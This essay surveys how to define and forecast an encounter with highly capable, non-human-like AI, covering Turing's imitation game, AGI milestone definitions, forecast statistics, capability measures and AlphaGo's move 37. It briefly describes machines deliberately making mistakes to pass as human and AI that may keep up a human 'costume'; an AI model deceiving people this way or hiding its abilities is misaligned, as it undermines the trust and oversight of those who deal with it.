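# Encountering highly capable AI unlike human minds: what would count, and when forecasters expect it

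## What makes an AI system capable, unlike humans, or both

An artificial intelligence (AI) system may be very good at intellectual work yet do it in a way no person would. Turing (1950) raised this possibility in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, before any such system existed. He asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". He called this a very strong objection to his own proposal but immediately set it aside.

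Turing proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. An interrogator types questions to two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. Turing saw that the rules favour the human. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would take that as proof that he cannot think. By the same reasoning, a machine could think in its own way and still lose. Turing replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. Failing the test therefore shows very little, although a pass counts in the machine's favour.

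Turing also assumed that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would. In one of his sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for half a minute and answers 105621, when the correct sum is 105721. Later in the paper, he explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The game therefore rewards a machine for hiding the differences that someone curious about unfamiliar minds would want to see.

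### The space of possible minds

Turing compared machines with human minds. In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed a wider comparison in "The structure of the space of possible minds". He argued that there is clearly more than one sort of mind, in a passage that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to combine what they had learned about animal cognition and about computers. He rejected both the idea of a single boundary between things with minds and things without, and the idea of a smooth scale from simple minds to sophisticated ones. If he was right, no single measure can capture how much a mind differs from ours, because it could be similar in one respect and very different in another.

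*The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes in that space the people and animals of this planet, any extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every kind of AI that someone might build. Shanahan's earlier essay *Conscious exotica* (2016) has a chart with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. The "exotica" are beings that would score high for consciousness and very low for human-likeness. Whether any AI system is conscious is a separate dispute, and a system can be both capable and unlike humans whether or not it feels anything. The chart is useful here because it gives human-likeness its own axis, which can vary independently of other properties, so this section keeps that axis and replaces consciousness with capability.

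Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treated every mind as a piece of software, concluded that the number of possible minds is infinite, and proposed a new field, "intellectology", to study them. An infinite number of possible minds leaves plenty of room for very strange ones, but we can't infer from this which kinds companies will actually build.

### Capability, unlikeness and contact

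People often conflate three things when they talk about meeting an advanced AI. The first is capability, which is how well a system performs and across how many kinds of task. The second is unlikeness, which is how far its inner workings, pattern of abilities or aims differ from a human's, regardless of how capable it is. The third is contact, which means that people deal with the system and can tell what they are dealing with.

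A system's capability and its unlikeness to humans can vary separately. A pocket calculator works nothing like a person but can do very little, while a human expert can do a great deal. A hypothetical alien scientist, from a species with its own evolutionary history, would be both highly capable and very unlike us. A chess engine is hard to classify because it beats every human player, by examining far more positions than a person could, but can do nothing else. Whether it counts as highly capable depends on whether breadth matters, and breadth matters a lot for most published forecasts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary.

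An AI system can be unlike humans in several ways. The first is in its inner workings. Turing warned against giving weight to materials. People were impressed that brains and computers both use electricity, but Charles Babbage had designed a computer out of wheels and cards. Turing thought the similarities worth looking for were "mathematical analogies of function". The same goes for differences. If a machine computes the same things as a human brain in the same way, being made of silicon does not make its thinking alien. Turing also wanted to allow for machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they operate, because they had arrived at them largely by experiment. It may be hard to say how different such a machine's workings are from a human's.

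The pattern of abilities is easier to observe. A system has jagged abilities if it is very skilled at some tasks but fails at others that humans find easier. A system can also be unlike humans in its aims. The alien scientist might reason about chemistry just as a human chemist does but want something from it that no human has ever wanted. A chatbot can write like a person while running on machinery that has little in common with a brain.

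Contact can fail even when the other two conditions are met. A company may use a powerful model internally before anyone else has access. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, says the AI company Anthropic began using its model Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and launched it on 7 April. During those six weeks, hardly anyone outside the company could have encountered it. Contact can also fail when millions of people use a system but mistake it for something more ordinary. For example, a machine that played Turing's imitation game perfectly could pass for a human.

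In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, draw a related distinction between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. These stages can be decades apart. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for automating all human labour, which requires deployment as well as ability, was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. Deployment does not guarantee an encounter, because a firm can deploy a system without its users understanding what it is. An encounter, as the term is used here, requires people to deal with an AI system that is highly capable and markedly unlike a human mind, and to be able to tell that it is both.

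### The message from the aliens

The best-known image of such an encounter comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), as TIME retells it, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." Humanity sends an automatic reply that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns. An earlier version appeared in a 2014 article in The Independent by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In that version, the aliens say they will arrive in a few decades, and humanity tells them to call when they get here and says "we'll leave the lights on".

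Russell's point was about preparation. People who received such a message from space would presumably drop everything, but in 2014 he and his co-authors found little serious research on the equivalent problem outside a few non-profit institutes. The comparison holds up well on that point. It also conveys, as the word "tool" does not, that AI systems might be cleverer than people and might not think the way people do.

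The alien analogy is inaccurate in a few ways, though. Aliens would arrive already formed, whereas people build AI systems, choose their designs and train many of them on enormous quantities of human writing. Russell himself, according to TIME's profile, spent the first half of his career hastening the arrival of the metaphorical aliens. A mind built from human text could be much more familiar to us than an alien one, or it could be familiar only on the surface, and we can't determine which from the analogy.

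The image of an alien landing also misleads about timing. AI systems arrive in successive versions, through products that people already use, so capability, unlikeness and contact may not all become obvious at once, as they would on the day of a landing. The date also depends on what companies and governments decide to do in the meantime, unlike the arrival of a spaceship already on its way, and forecasts should be read with that in mind.

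### The milestones that forecasters date

Forecasters need events to predict that are more definite than the arrival of highly capable AI. A widely used set of milestones comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress. The milestones below are in order of difficulty. "Research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

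| Milestone | Meaning | How the group makes it precise |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, it matches the output of the human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | It qualifies as an AC and, on 1% of the computing power, has the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
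| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It does those jobs at a level as far above the best human as twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

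The first two concern AI companies' own work. They come first because the model is largely about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The step from research skill to general ability is weaker, and the group itself describes it as very rough.

The "twice" in the last row has an exact meaning. To place an AI on the scale, one imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the relevant population, as if from parallel Earths, and finds the AI's percentile *p* among them. The inverse of the normal (bell-curve) distribution turns that percentile into a number of standard deviations *s* above the median, the standard deviation being the usual unit of spread. Superintelligence then requires

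*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)].

Since the median is zero, an ASI must be three times as far above it as the best human. If the best human is 4 standard deviations above the median, the ASI must be 12 above. No real population includes anyone that far above the median, so the figure is an extrapolation well beyond what testers could check against real people.

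The formula measures capability by comparison with humans. An alien scientist and a hugely improved human one could therefore rank equally, and none of the four definitions would distinguish them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) instead defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, but this definition also considers only capability.

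### What a forecast date means

Even with the milestone fixed, "when do you expect it?" has several correct answers. Suppose a forecaster holds these invented beliefs about some milestone, counting years from today:

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% |
| 4 | 14% | 47% |
| 5 | 10% | 57% |
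| 6 to 10 | 18% | 75% |
| 11 to 30 | 15% | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | |

The mode, or single most likely year, is year 3, but the forecaster sees a two-in-three chance that the milestone will not have happened by the end of that year. The median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have happened, falls in year 5. The date by which it has a 10% chance of having happened falls in year 2, and may matter most to someone who must finish preparing in time. The forecast has no ordinary average date because it includes some chance that the milestone never happens.

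News coverage has already confused these figures. The group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, was named for a year close to the one its authors considered most likely (the mode). In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers, including the Guardian, had compared that mode with the output of a new model run on median assumptions. The forecasters' views had moved later, but part of the delay that readers saw came from the change of statistic. The output of a model run with every input at its median is a further statistic, which can differ noticeably from the median of many simulated futures.

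Some forecasts are also conditional. Since its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Its earlier forecasts were unclear on this point, because its supplementary notes implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The group now considers the conditional forecast more informative than a guess at how likely various slowdowns are.

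The condition can change the forecast considerably. Suppose the table above assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the forecaster also sees a 30% chance of one that would push every arrival date back by five years. The chance of arrival by the end of year 5 then drops from 57% to about 40% (0.7 × 57%, since nothing can arrive before year 6 in the slowed-down cases). If the chances within years 6 to 10 are even, the median moves from year 5 to early in year 8. The mode stays at year 3 and the 10% date stays in year 2. Two people could therefore agree completely about the technology and publish medians three years apart because only one of them accounted for a possible slowdown. If a government did impose a pause and year 5 passed without the milestone, the conditional forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because it assumed no slowdown.

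## Proposed criteria for a meaningful encounter

Forecasters can agree about the technology and still publish different dates because they have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement over AGI to differing definitions, but people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions. An encounter with a capable and unfamiliar mind has no standard definition either, but researchers have proposed tests for several things close to it. Some tests compare a machine with people, some score any agent on a scale that makes no reference to people, and others depend on what happens when people interact with an unfamiliar mind or ask it to discover something.

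### Comparison with human ability

The term AGI has implied a comparison with people from the start. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that would rival the human brain and could work almost anywhere that otherwise needs human intelligence.

Turing's imitation game demands the closest resemblance of all the human comparisons. Turing himself saw that a capable machine might lose it, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects further objections. Some critics call the game a test of humanness because it rewards imitation. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle objected that a machine might win without any intelligence, perhaps by looking up its replies in an enormous table. The result also depends on the judges. At least one judge mistook a human player for a machine because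 "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". A very knowledgeable machine that did not try to disguise itself would lose in the same way.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that a system resemble a person. It rates systems by depth (how well they perform) and breadth (how many kinds of task they can do). An Emerging system performs as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A Competent one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. On this scale, the Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso, and the general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*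 (2025).

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper lists the six principles behind these levels. One is to focus on capabilities and not processes, which deliberately leaves out how unlike a human the system is. Another is to focus on potential and not deployment, which leaves out whether anybody has encountered the system. Both choices make sense for tracking capability, but they mean that a system could reach the top level without anyone learning whether it thinks as we do. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme treats a system as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

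Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make the comparison with people more exact in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI with at least the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by looking for groups of mental tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Each of the ten areas on the list contributes up to 10 percentage points to an AI's score.

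| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
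| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and retaining them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

One strength of the list is that nobody designed it to suit a particular machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists fixed the ten areas in advance, so a system can't pass by excelling only at the few that favour it. It also notes that covering ten areas is not evidence that a system can transfer its skills to conditions it has never met.

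The total itself can mislead because it hides GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which gives GPT-5's total as 58%, objects that adding up the areas lets strength in one compensate for complete absence in another. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead, which is about the harshest alternative, GPT-5's total would have been zero.

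Further progress in a subject also adds nothing to the total once a system has full marks, as GPT-5 did for mathematics in 2025. Since then, AI agents have proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, a result that Genewein and colleagues cite. AI has also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Neither result would raise a newer model's score, because the scale stops at what a well-educated adult can do.

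The 57% is also more than a year old. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports more recent measurements on a different scale, with two Gemini 3 models from Google scoring highest overall. The systems differed in level but had much the same strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in knowledge of facts, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, using means to reach ends, and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight). This order of difficulty looks odd from a human point of view, because infants acquire object permanence long before they can talk.

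The Hendrycks test is especially hard on minds unlike ours because it measures narrow abilities separately. The team chose this approach partly because a system might solve broader tasks through "compensatory strategies", using a strength to get round a weakness. A mind unlike ours would probably do this often. For example, a machine that can't form lasting memories might keep superb notes. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would count the notes, because they want to test the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

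The framework from Burnell and colleagues also has ten headings, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. It rates a system on each by the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The framework is still a proposal, and its published profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that AI systems are likely to have cognitive processes that humans lack. A list drawn from human psychology leaves those processes out, even if they contribute a lot to what a system can do.

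Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has a stricter standard. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he calls an artificial agent "minimal AGI" if it can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI" if it covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional feats such as creating a new scientific theory or a symphony. He would first test a system on a broad set of ordinary tasks. If it passed them all, teams of people would spend months, with full access to it, looking for something it does worse than a person. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he reasoned that the machine may still fall short at some task, but if nobody can find that task with some effort, the machine is an AGI for practical purposes.

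Legg's search for weak points prevents a system from passing with an impressive but hollow performance, but it also fails a system for a single ordinary weakness, whatever else the system can do. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that combine people and machines, represents each person's scores at different kinds of work as a point. The smallest shape without dents that contains all these points includes every average profile that a firm staffed only by people can achieve. In the model, an AI inside the shape counts as minimal AGI (in a sense different from Legg's), and an AI that dominates the whole shape counts as superintelligent.

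Suppose three people score (8, 3), (3, 8) and (2, 2) at mathematics and planning. An AI at (4, 4) lies inside the triangle formed by their scores, and one at (10, 10) outscores all three people at both skills. An AI at (30, 1) does neither, because it scores nearly four times as high as the best human at mathematics but lower than everyone at planning. Nobody would call it minimal AGI or superintelligence, but mathematicians would notice it.

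Genewein and colleagues list among recent achievements an AI that found and checked nearly a thousand ways for a user to gain unauthorised powers in the Linux operating system, and drafted the fixes. An attacker with such a system would be dangerous even if it could not follow a musical beat or remember last week's conversation. Comparisons with humans are most likely to miss this kind of mind, which has a few enormous strengths and some elementary gaps.

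*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the comparison altogether. It argues that "human level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ greatly in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way of combining the results. Humans are not fully general either, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that any computer can do easily. The paper concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison. This criticism of the phrase is fair, but Burnell and colleagues show how to answer part of it by naming the sample of people and the tasks. Their approach still cannot provide a scale on which humans have no special place.

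### Measures meant to be neutral about the kind of mind

Legg had attempted such a scale long before he worked on human comparisons. In 2007 he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted to score humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots by the same rule. They borrowed an idea from research on animals. An experimenter can't explain a task to a rat, so the experimenter rewards the right response with food and watches how well the rat learns. Legg and Hutter treated every task in this way. An agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. They describe intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn that into a formula:

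Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after a given history |
| E | The set of all environments that have computable probabilities and never pay out more than 1 in total |
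| V(μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in μ, between 0 and 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more elaborate formula, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, also produces those four numbers but continues with 58, and the examiner would mark 58 wrong.

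The effect of the weights shows up in a world with only two environments, whose complexities are 2 bits and 4 bits:

| | Simple environment | Complex environment | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2^(−2) = 0.25 | 2^(−4) = 0.0625 | |
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.225 + 0.0125 = 0.2375 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.1875 |

Agent A scores higher, although B has the better unweighted average (0.75 against 0.55) and a perfect result in the complex environment. With these rewards, A scores higher whenever the second environment is more than one bit more complex than the first, and the two agents tie at exactly one bit. A complex environment is not necessarily difficult, because it might give the full reward whatever the agent does.

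The complexities depend on which computer the programs are written for, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the machine alters the program lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but in a small example that can be enough to reverse the ranking. If a different machine made both descriptions 3 bits long, A would score 0.1375 and B 0.1875. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem and expect it to matter little for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but they had found no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If that objection holds, there is no principled reason to prefer A to B.

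Legg and Hutter estimated how some real and hypothetical agents would score on their measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, so they wondered whether people would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms.

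Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested sampling environments at random and weighting the results, and Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. José Hernández-Orallo had already built a related test, the C-Test, from letter sequences of known complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. People have taken the test, with sensible results, but it covers only the prediction and completion of patterns, far less than the full range of computable environments.

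The Legg–Hutter score is very attractive to anyone interested in unfamiliar minds because it doesn't penalize an agent for being alien. However, it also doesn't measure how much an agent differs from humans. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, so two agents with equal scores could work in the same way or have nothing in common. The score can also rank a strong specialist below a mediocre generalist. It gives no weight to what people care about, so skill at curing disease counts for no more than skill at an equally complex but pointless game.

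Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, returned to the score in 2026. They say their use of it is "not literal". They use it to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum with no natural stopping point at the human level, so they do not need to draw exact boundaries. They set approximate boundaries by comparison with people. They define AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define ASI as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They fixed the technology at 2010 because experts who could use any tool might build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

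They add that AIXI is a method of learning, so anyone applying the score to current systems should compare it with the method that produces a language model, including its training, and not with the finished model. They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest. This restriction gives up some of the neutrality that made the score appealing.

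In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that the neutrality of Legg and Hutter's definition is an illusion. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. A method can be good only for some range of problems, so intelligence, including human intelligence, is always relative to a range. People can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points by eye, but do badly when asked for the longest. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares this with physical fitness, which lets an athlete run, swim and climb but would not help on the surface of Venus.

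Chollet concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". The theorem alone doesn't establish this against Legg and Hutter, who never proposed weighting environments equally. But it does show that any such measure depends on its weights, so the question is still whether a preference for simple environments is justified or is just another choice of range. Chollet also argues, more practically, that the tasks people care about are the only range researchers can meaningfully work with "at this time". He grants that intelligence very different from ours could exist and have value. He observes that people have been bad at recognising it, and don't call octopus camouflage or a market intelligent because these aren't sufficiently human-like.

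His reply is therefore more convincing as advice about measurement than as a claim about which minds could matter. If a mind shared none of our interests or abilities, we would have no use for a score. The hard cases are minds that partly overlap with ours, like the AI at (30, 1). Measuring them in human terms captures only the overlap.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from anything it has met. His example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to win. His measure detects that kind of brittleness. It also gives a low score to a system that has become extremely capable through sheer volume of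 training, although people competing against that system would still face its full skill.

### Interaction and discovery

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) proposes that people should judge whether an exotic entity is conscious by "engineering an encounter" with it, rather than by scoring it. This means getting into a position to interact with it in light of whatever purposes they can discern in its behaviour. Such an encounter is fairly easy with an octopus, since a diver can follow it, look it in the eye and put new objects within its reach. After long acquaintance, the diver may or may not come to treat the octopus as a fellow conscious being. Other people's attitudes shift too, as in Britain, where Parliament recognised octopuses as sentient in 2022 after a scientific review of their behaviour and nervous systems.

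Shanahan's harder example is a featureless white cube found on the Moon. It does nothing except give off a peculiar pattern of heat. Scientists work out that the activity inside is a kind of computation. After much study, they interpret it as two processes, one that simulates a world of objects in space and another that controls a body in that world. Engineers then find a way to put a body of their own into the simulation, so a person can meet the creature in the cube and begin to learn what it is like. Shanahan admits that the story is fanciful, partly because the aliens might live on a completely different timescale.

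He makes this proposal about consciousness, but some of it also applies to highly capable AI. An encounter may take a lot of work to arrange, and people could own the cube for decades without having one. An encounter also requires them to discern purposes in what the other party does. Their evidence must be public, consisting of behaviour and mechanism that other people can examine and dispute.

Shanahan's requirement of a body carries over less well. He holds that nobody can have an encounter with a simple chatbot, even in principle, because it does not inhabit a world that we share. In his view, giving it images, memory and software tools would not change this, but putting it in a robot would, as would giving it a body in a simulated world that a person can enter with a headset. He argues that we learned to use words like "pain" and "aware" among creatures who move about, handle the same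 objects and look at each other. That argument concerns the language of consciousness, whereas a person can find out through text alone whether a system is good at mathematics, by giving it problems and checking the answers.

Some of the unlikeness is also visible in text. Shanahan describes a language model as playing many possible characters at once, with each reply selecting one path from a branching tree of conversations. A user can go back to an earlier point, generate a different reply and meet a slightly different character, which is impossible with a person. He considers the behaviour very human-like on the surface but what goes on underneath "radically exotic".

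His criterion leaves open an important case, in which an entity's behaviour is complex but makes no sense even to the cleverest people who study it. Shanahan calls this the "void of inscrutability" and thinks words like "conscious" would not apply there. An inscrutable system could still be extremely capable, and whether people could recognise a truly alien mind is a separate question.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* considers what such a meeting would be like for the people in it. He regrets that discussions of AI usually offer a choice between "tool" and "competitor", and wants room for curiosity and respect. His model of a good encounter is the film-maker Craig Foster's with an octopus, which he dived to visit every day until it reached out and touched his hand. Carlsmith also picks out the moment in the film *Arrival* when humans and aliens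 first exchange written signs, because each side then knows the other is there. He recalls wanting to ask GPT-3, the 2020 forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, "what are you?"

Carlsmith also gives an example of such a meeting going wrong, in which Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzly bears, petting and talking to them, before one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clear up the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects AI, by contrast, to be "wearing human costumes", because companies train it to seem human and it may have its own incentives to keep up the appearance. He expects a time when even confident people should admit that these systems are something other than spreadsheets, bears or humans.

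This feeling comes closer than any score to capturing the unlikeness and the contact in an encounter, but it isn't evidence of capability. Carlsmith had it with GPT-3, a weak system by 2026 standards, and describes a similar feeling about tiny translucent creatures in an aquarium. The feeling is evidence that someone has stopped taking a thing for granted. The costume can also prevent it, so a person might talk to a far stronger system every day and notice nothing unusual.

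DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Einstein completed the theory in 1915. By 1911 he had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. The system would therefore start with an unexplained observation and some of the theory's ingredients, but not its main idea, that matter curves space and time.

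The date matters because every recent language model has been trained on texts about relativity, so a model that explains it might only be repeating a textbook. Even a few later documents in the training data would invalidate the result, and a hint in the examiner's question might too. If both were avoided, success would be strong evidence of original scientific ability, the kind Legg reserves for full AGI. It would go beyond the recent results in mathematics in one respect, because those answered questions that people had already stated precisely, whereas Einstein had to work out what kind of theory was missing.

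The test restricts where the idea can come from, but it could allow the system to reach the idea in different ways. In 1911 Einstein published a figure for how far the sun's gravity bends starlight that was half the correct value. A system that produced the right figure, and the right drift for Mercury's orbit, would have made an advance that anyone could check, even if its mathematics looked nothing like his. Requiring Einstein's own equations would exclude such a system. Passing the test would not show whether the system was unlike a human, because a human has already made this discovery, and failing would show even less, because hardly any human could make it.

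### The criteria applied to three systems

The table below applies these criteria to a chess engine, a current language model and a hypothetical Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), one of the AI Futures Project's milestones. Many of the SAR entries are open because the milestone's definition covers only AI research. An SAR could be bad at music, have no body and never communicate with anyone outside its company.

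| Criterion | Chess engine | Current language model | Hypothetical SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Fails, because it cannot hold a conversation | Could win by imitating a person, which would hide how unlike one it is | Could fail, because the milestone does not require human-like conversation |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Superhuman, but narrow | Superhuman at many tasks but not yet general enough for Competent AGI, in the view of Genewein and colleagues | Far above most experts in AI research; level across other tasks unknown |
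| Ten ability areas (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Close to 0% | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 | Unknown; it could lack hearing and score nothing there |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Fails | Fails as long as testers can find an ordinary task that people do better | Could fail on an everyday task that has nothing to do with research |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Very low | Not measured, and strictly a score for the learning method and not the trained model | Unknown; skill in one field adds little |
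| Efficiency at acquiring skills (Chollet) | None if it cannot learn, whatever its playing strength | Depends on how little experience it needs for a truly new task | Could be modest, if its research skill came from enormous training |
| Engineered encounter (Shanahan) | Not possible, as there is no creature in a shared world to meet | Not possible with a chatbot; possible if it controls a robot or a virtual body | Possible only if somebody gives it a body |
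| Meeting an "Other" (Carlsmith) | Unlikely to feel like one | Felt like one to Carlsmith as early as GPT-3 | Possible for the staff who work with it, if its human manner does not mislead them |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | Fails | Requires a new model, because existing ones have read about relativity | Has skill at choosing research directions, but in AI and not necessarily in physics |

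## The view that the encounter has already happened

People who think we have already met capable, unfamiliar minds can point to dated events. The earliest they usually mention is a move in a board game.

### Games

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Go players conventionally thought that a stone there would give the opponent too much territory along the side, and some commentators thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten a few months earlier, concluded that it was "not a human move", Cade Metz reported in Wired. AlphaGo won that game and took the match four games to one.

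One part of AlphaGo had learned from records of human games to predict what a person would play next, and it gave move 37 a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The program's search, which also drew on what it had learned by playing against itself, rated the move far more highly. But people can sometimes find moves that were rated this unlikely. In the fourth game Lee played move 78, which AlphaGo had also put at about 1 in 10,000, and he won.

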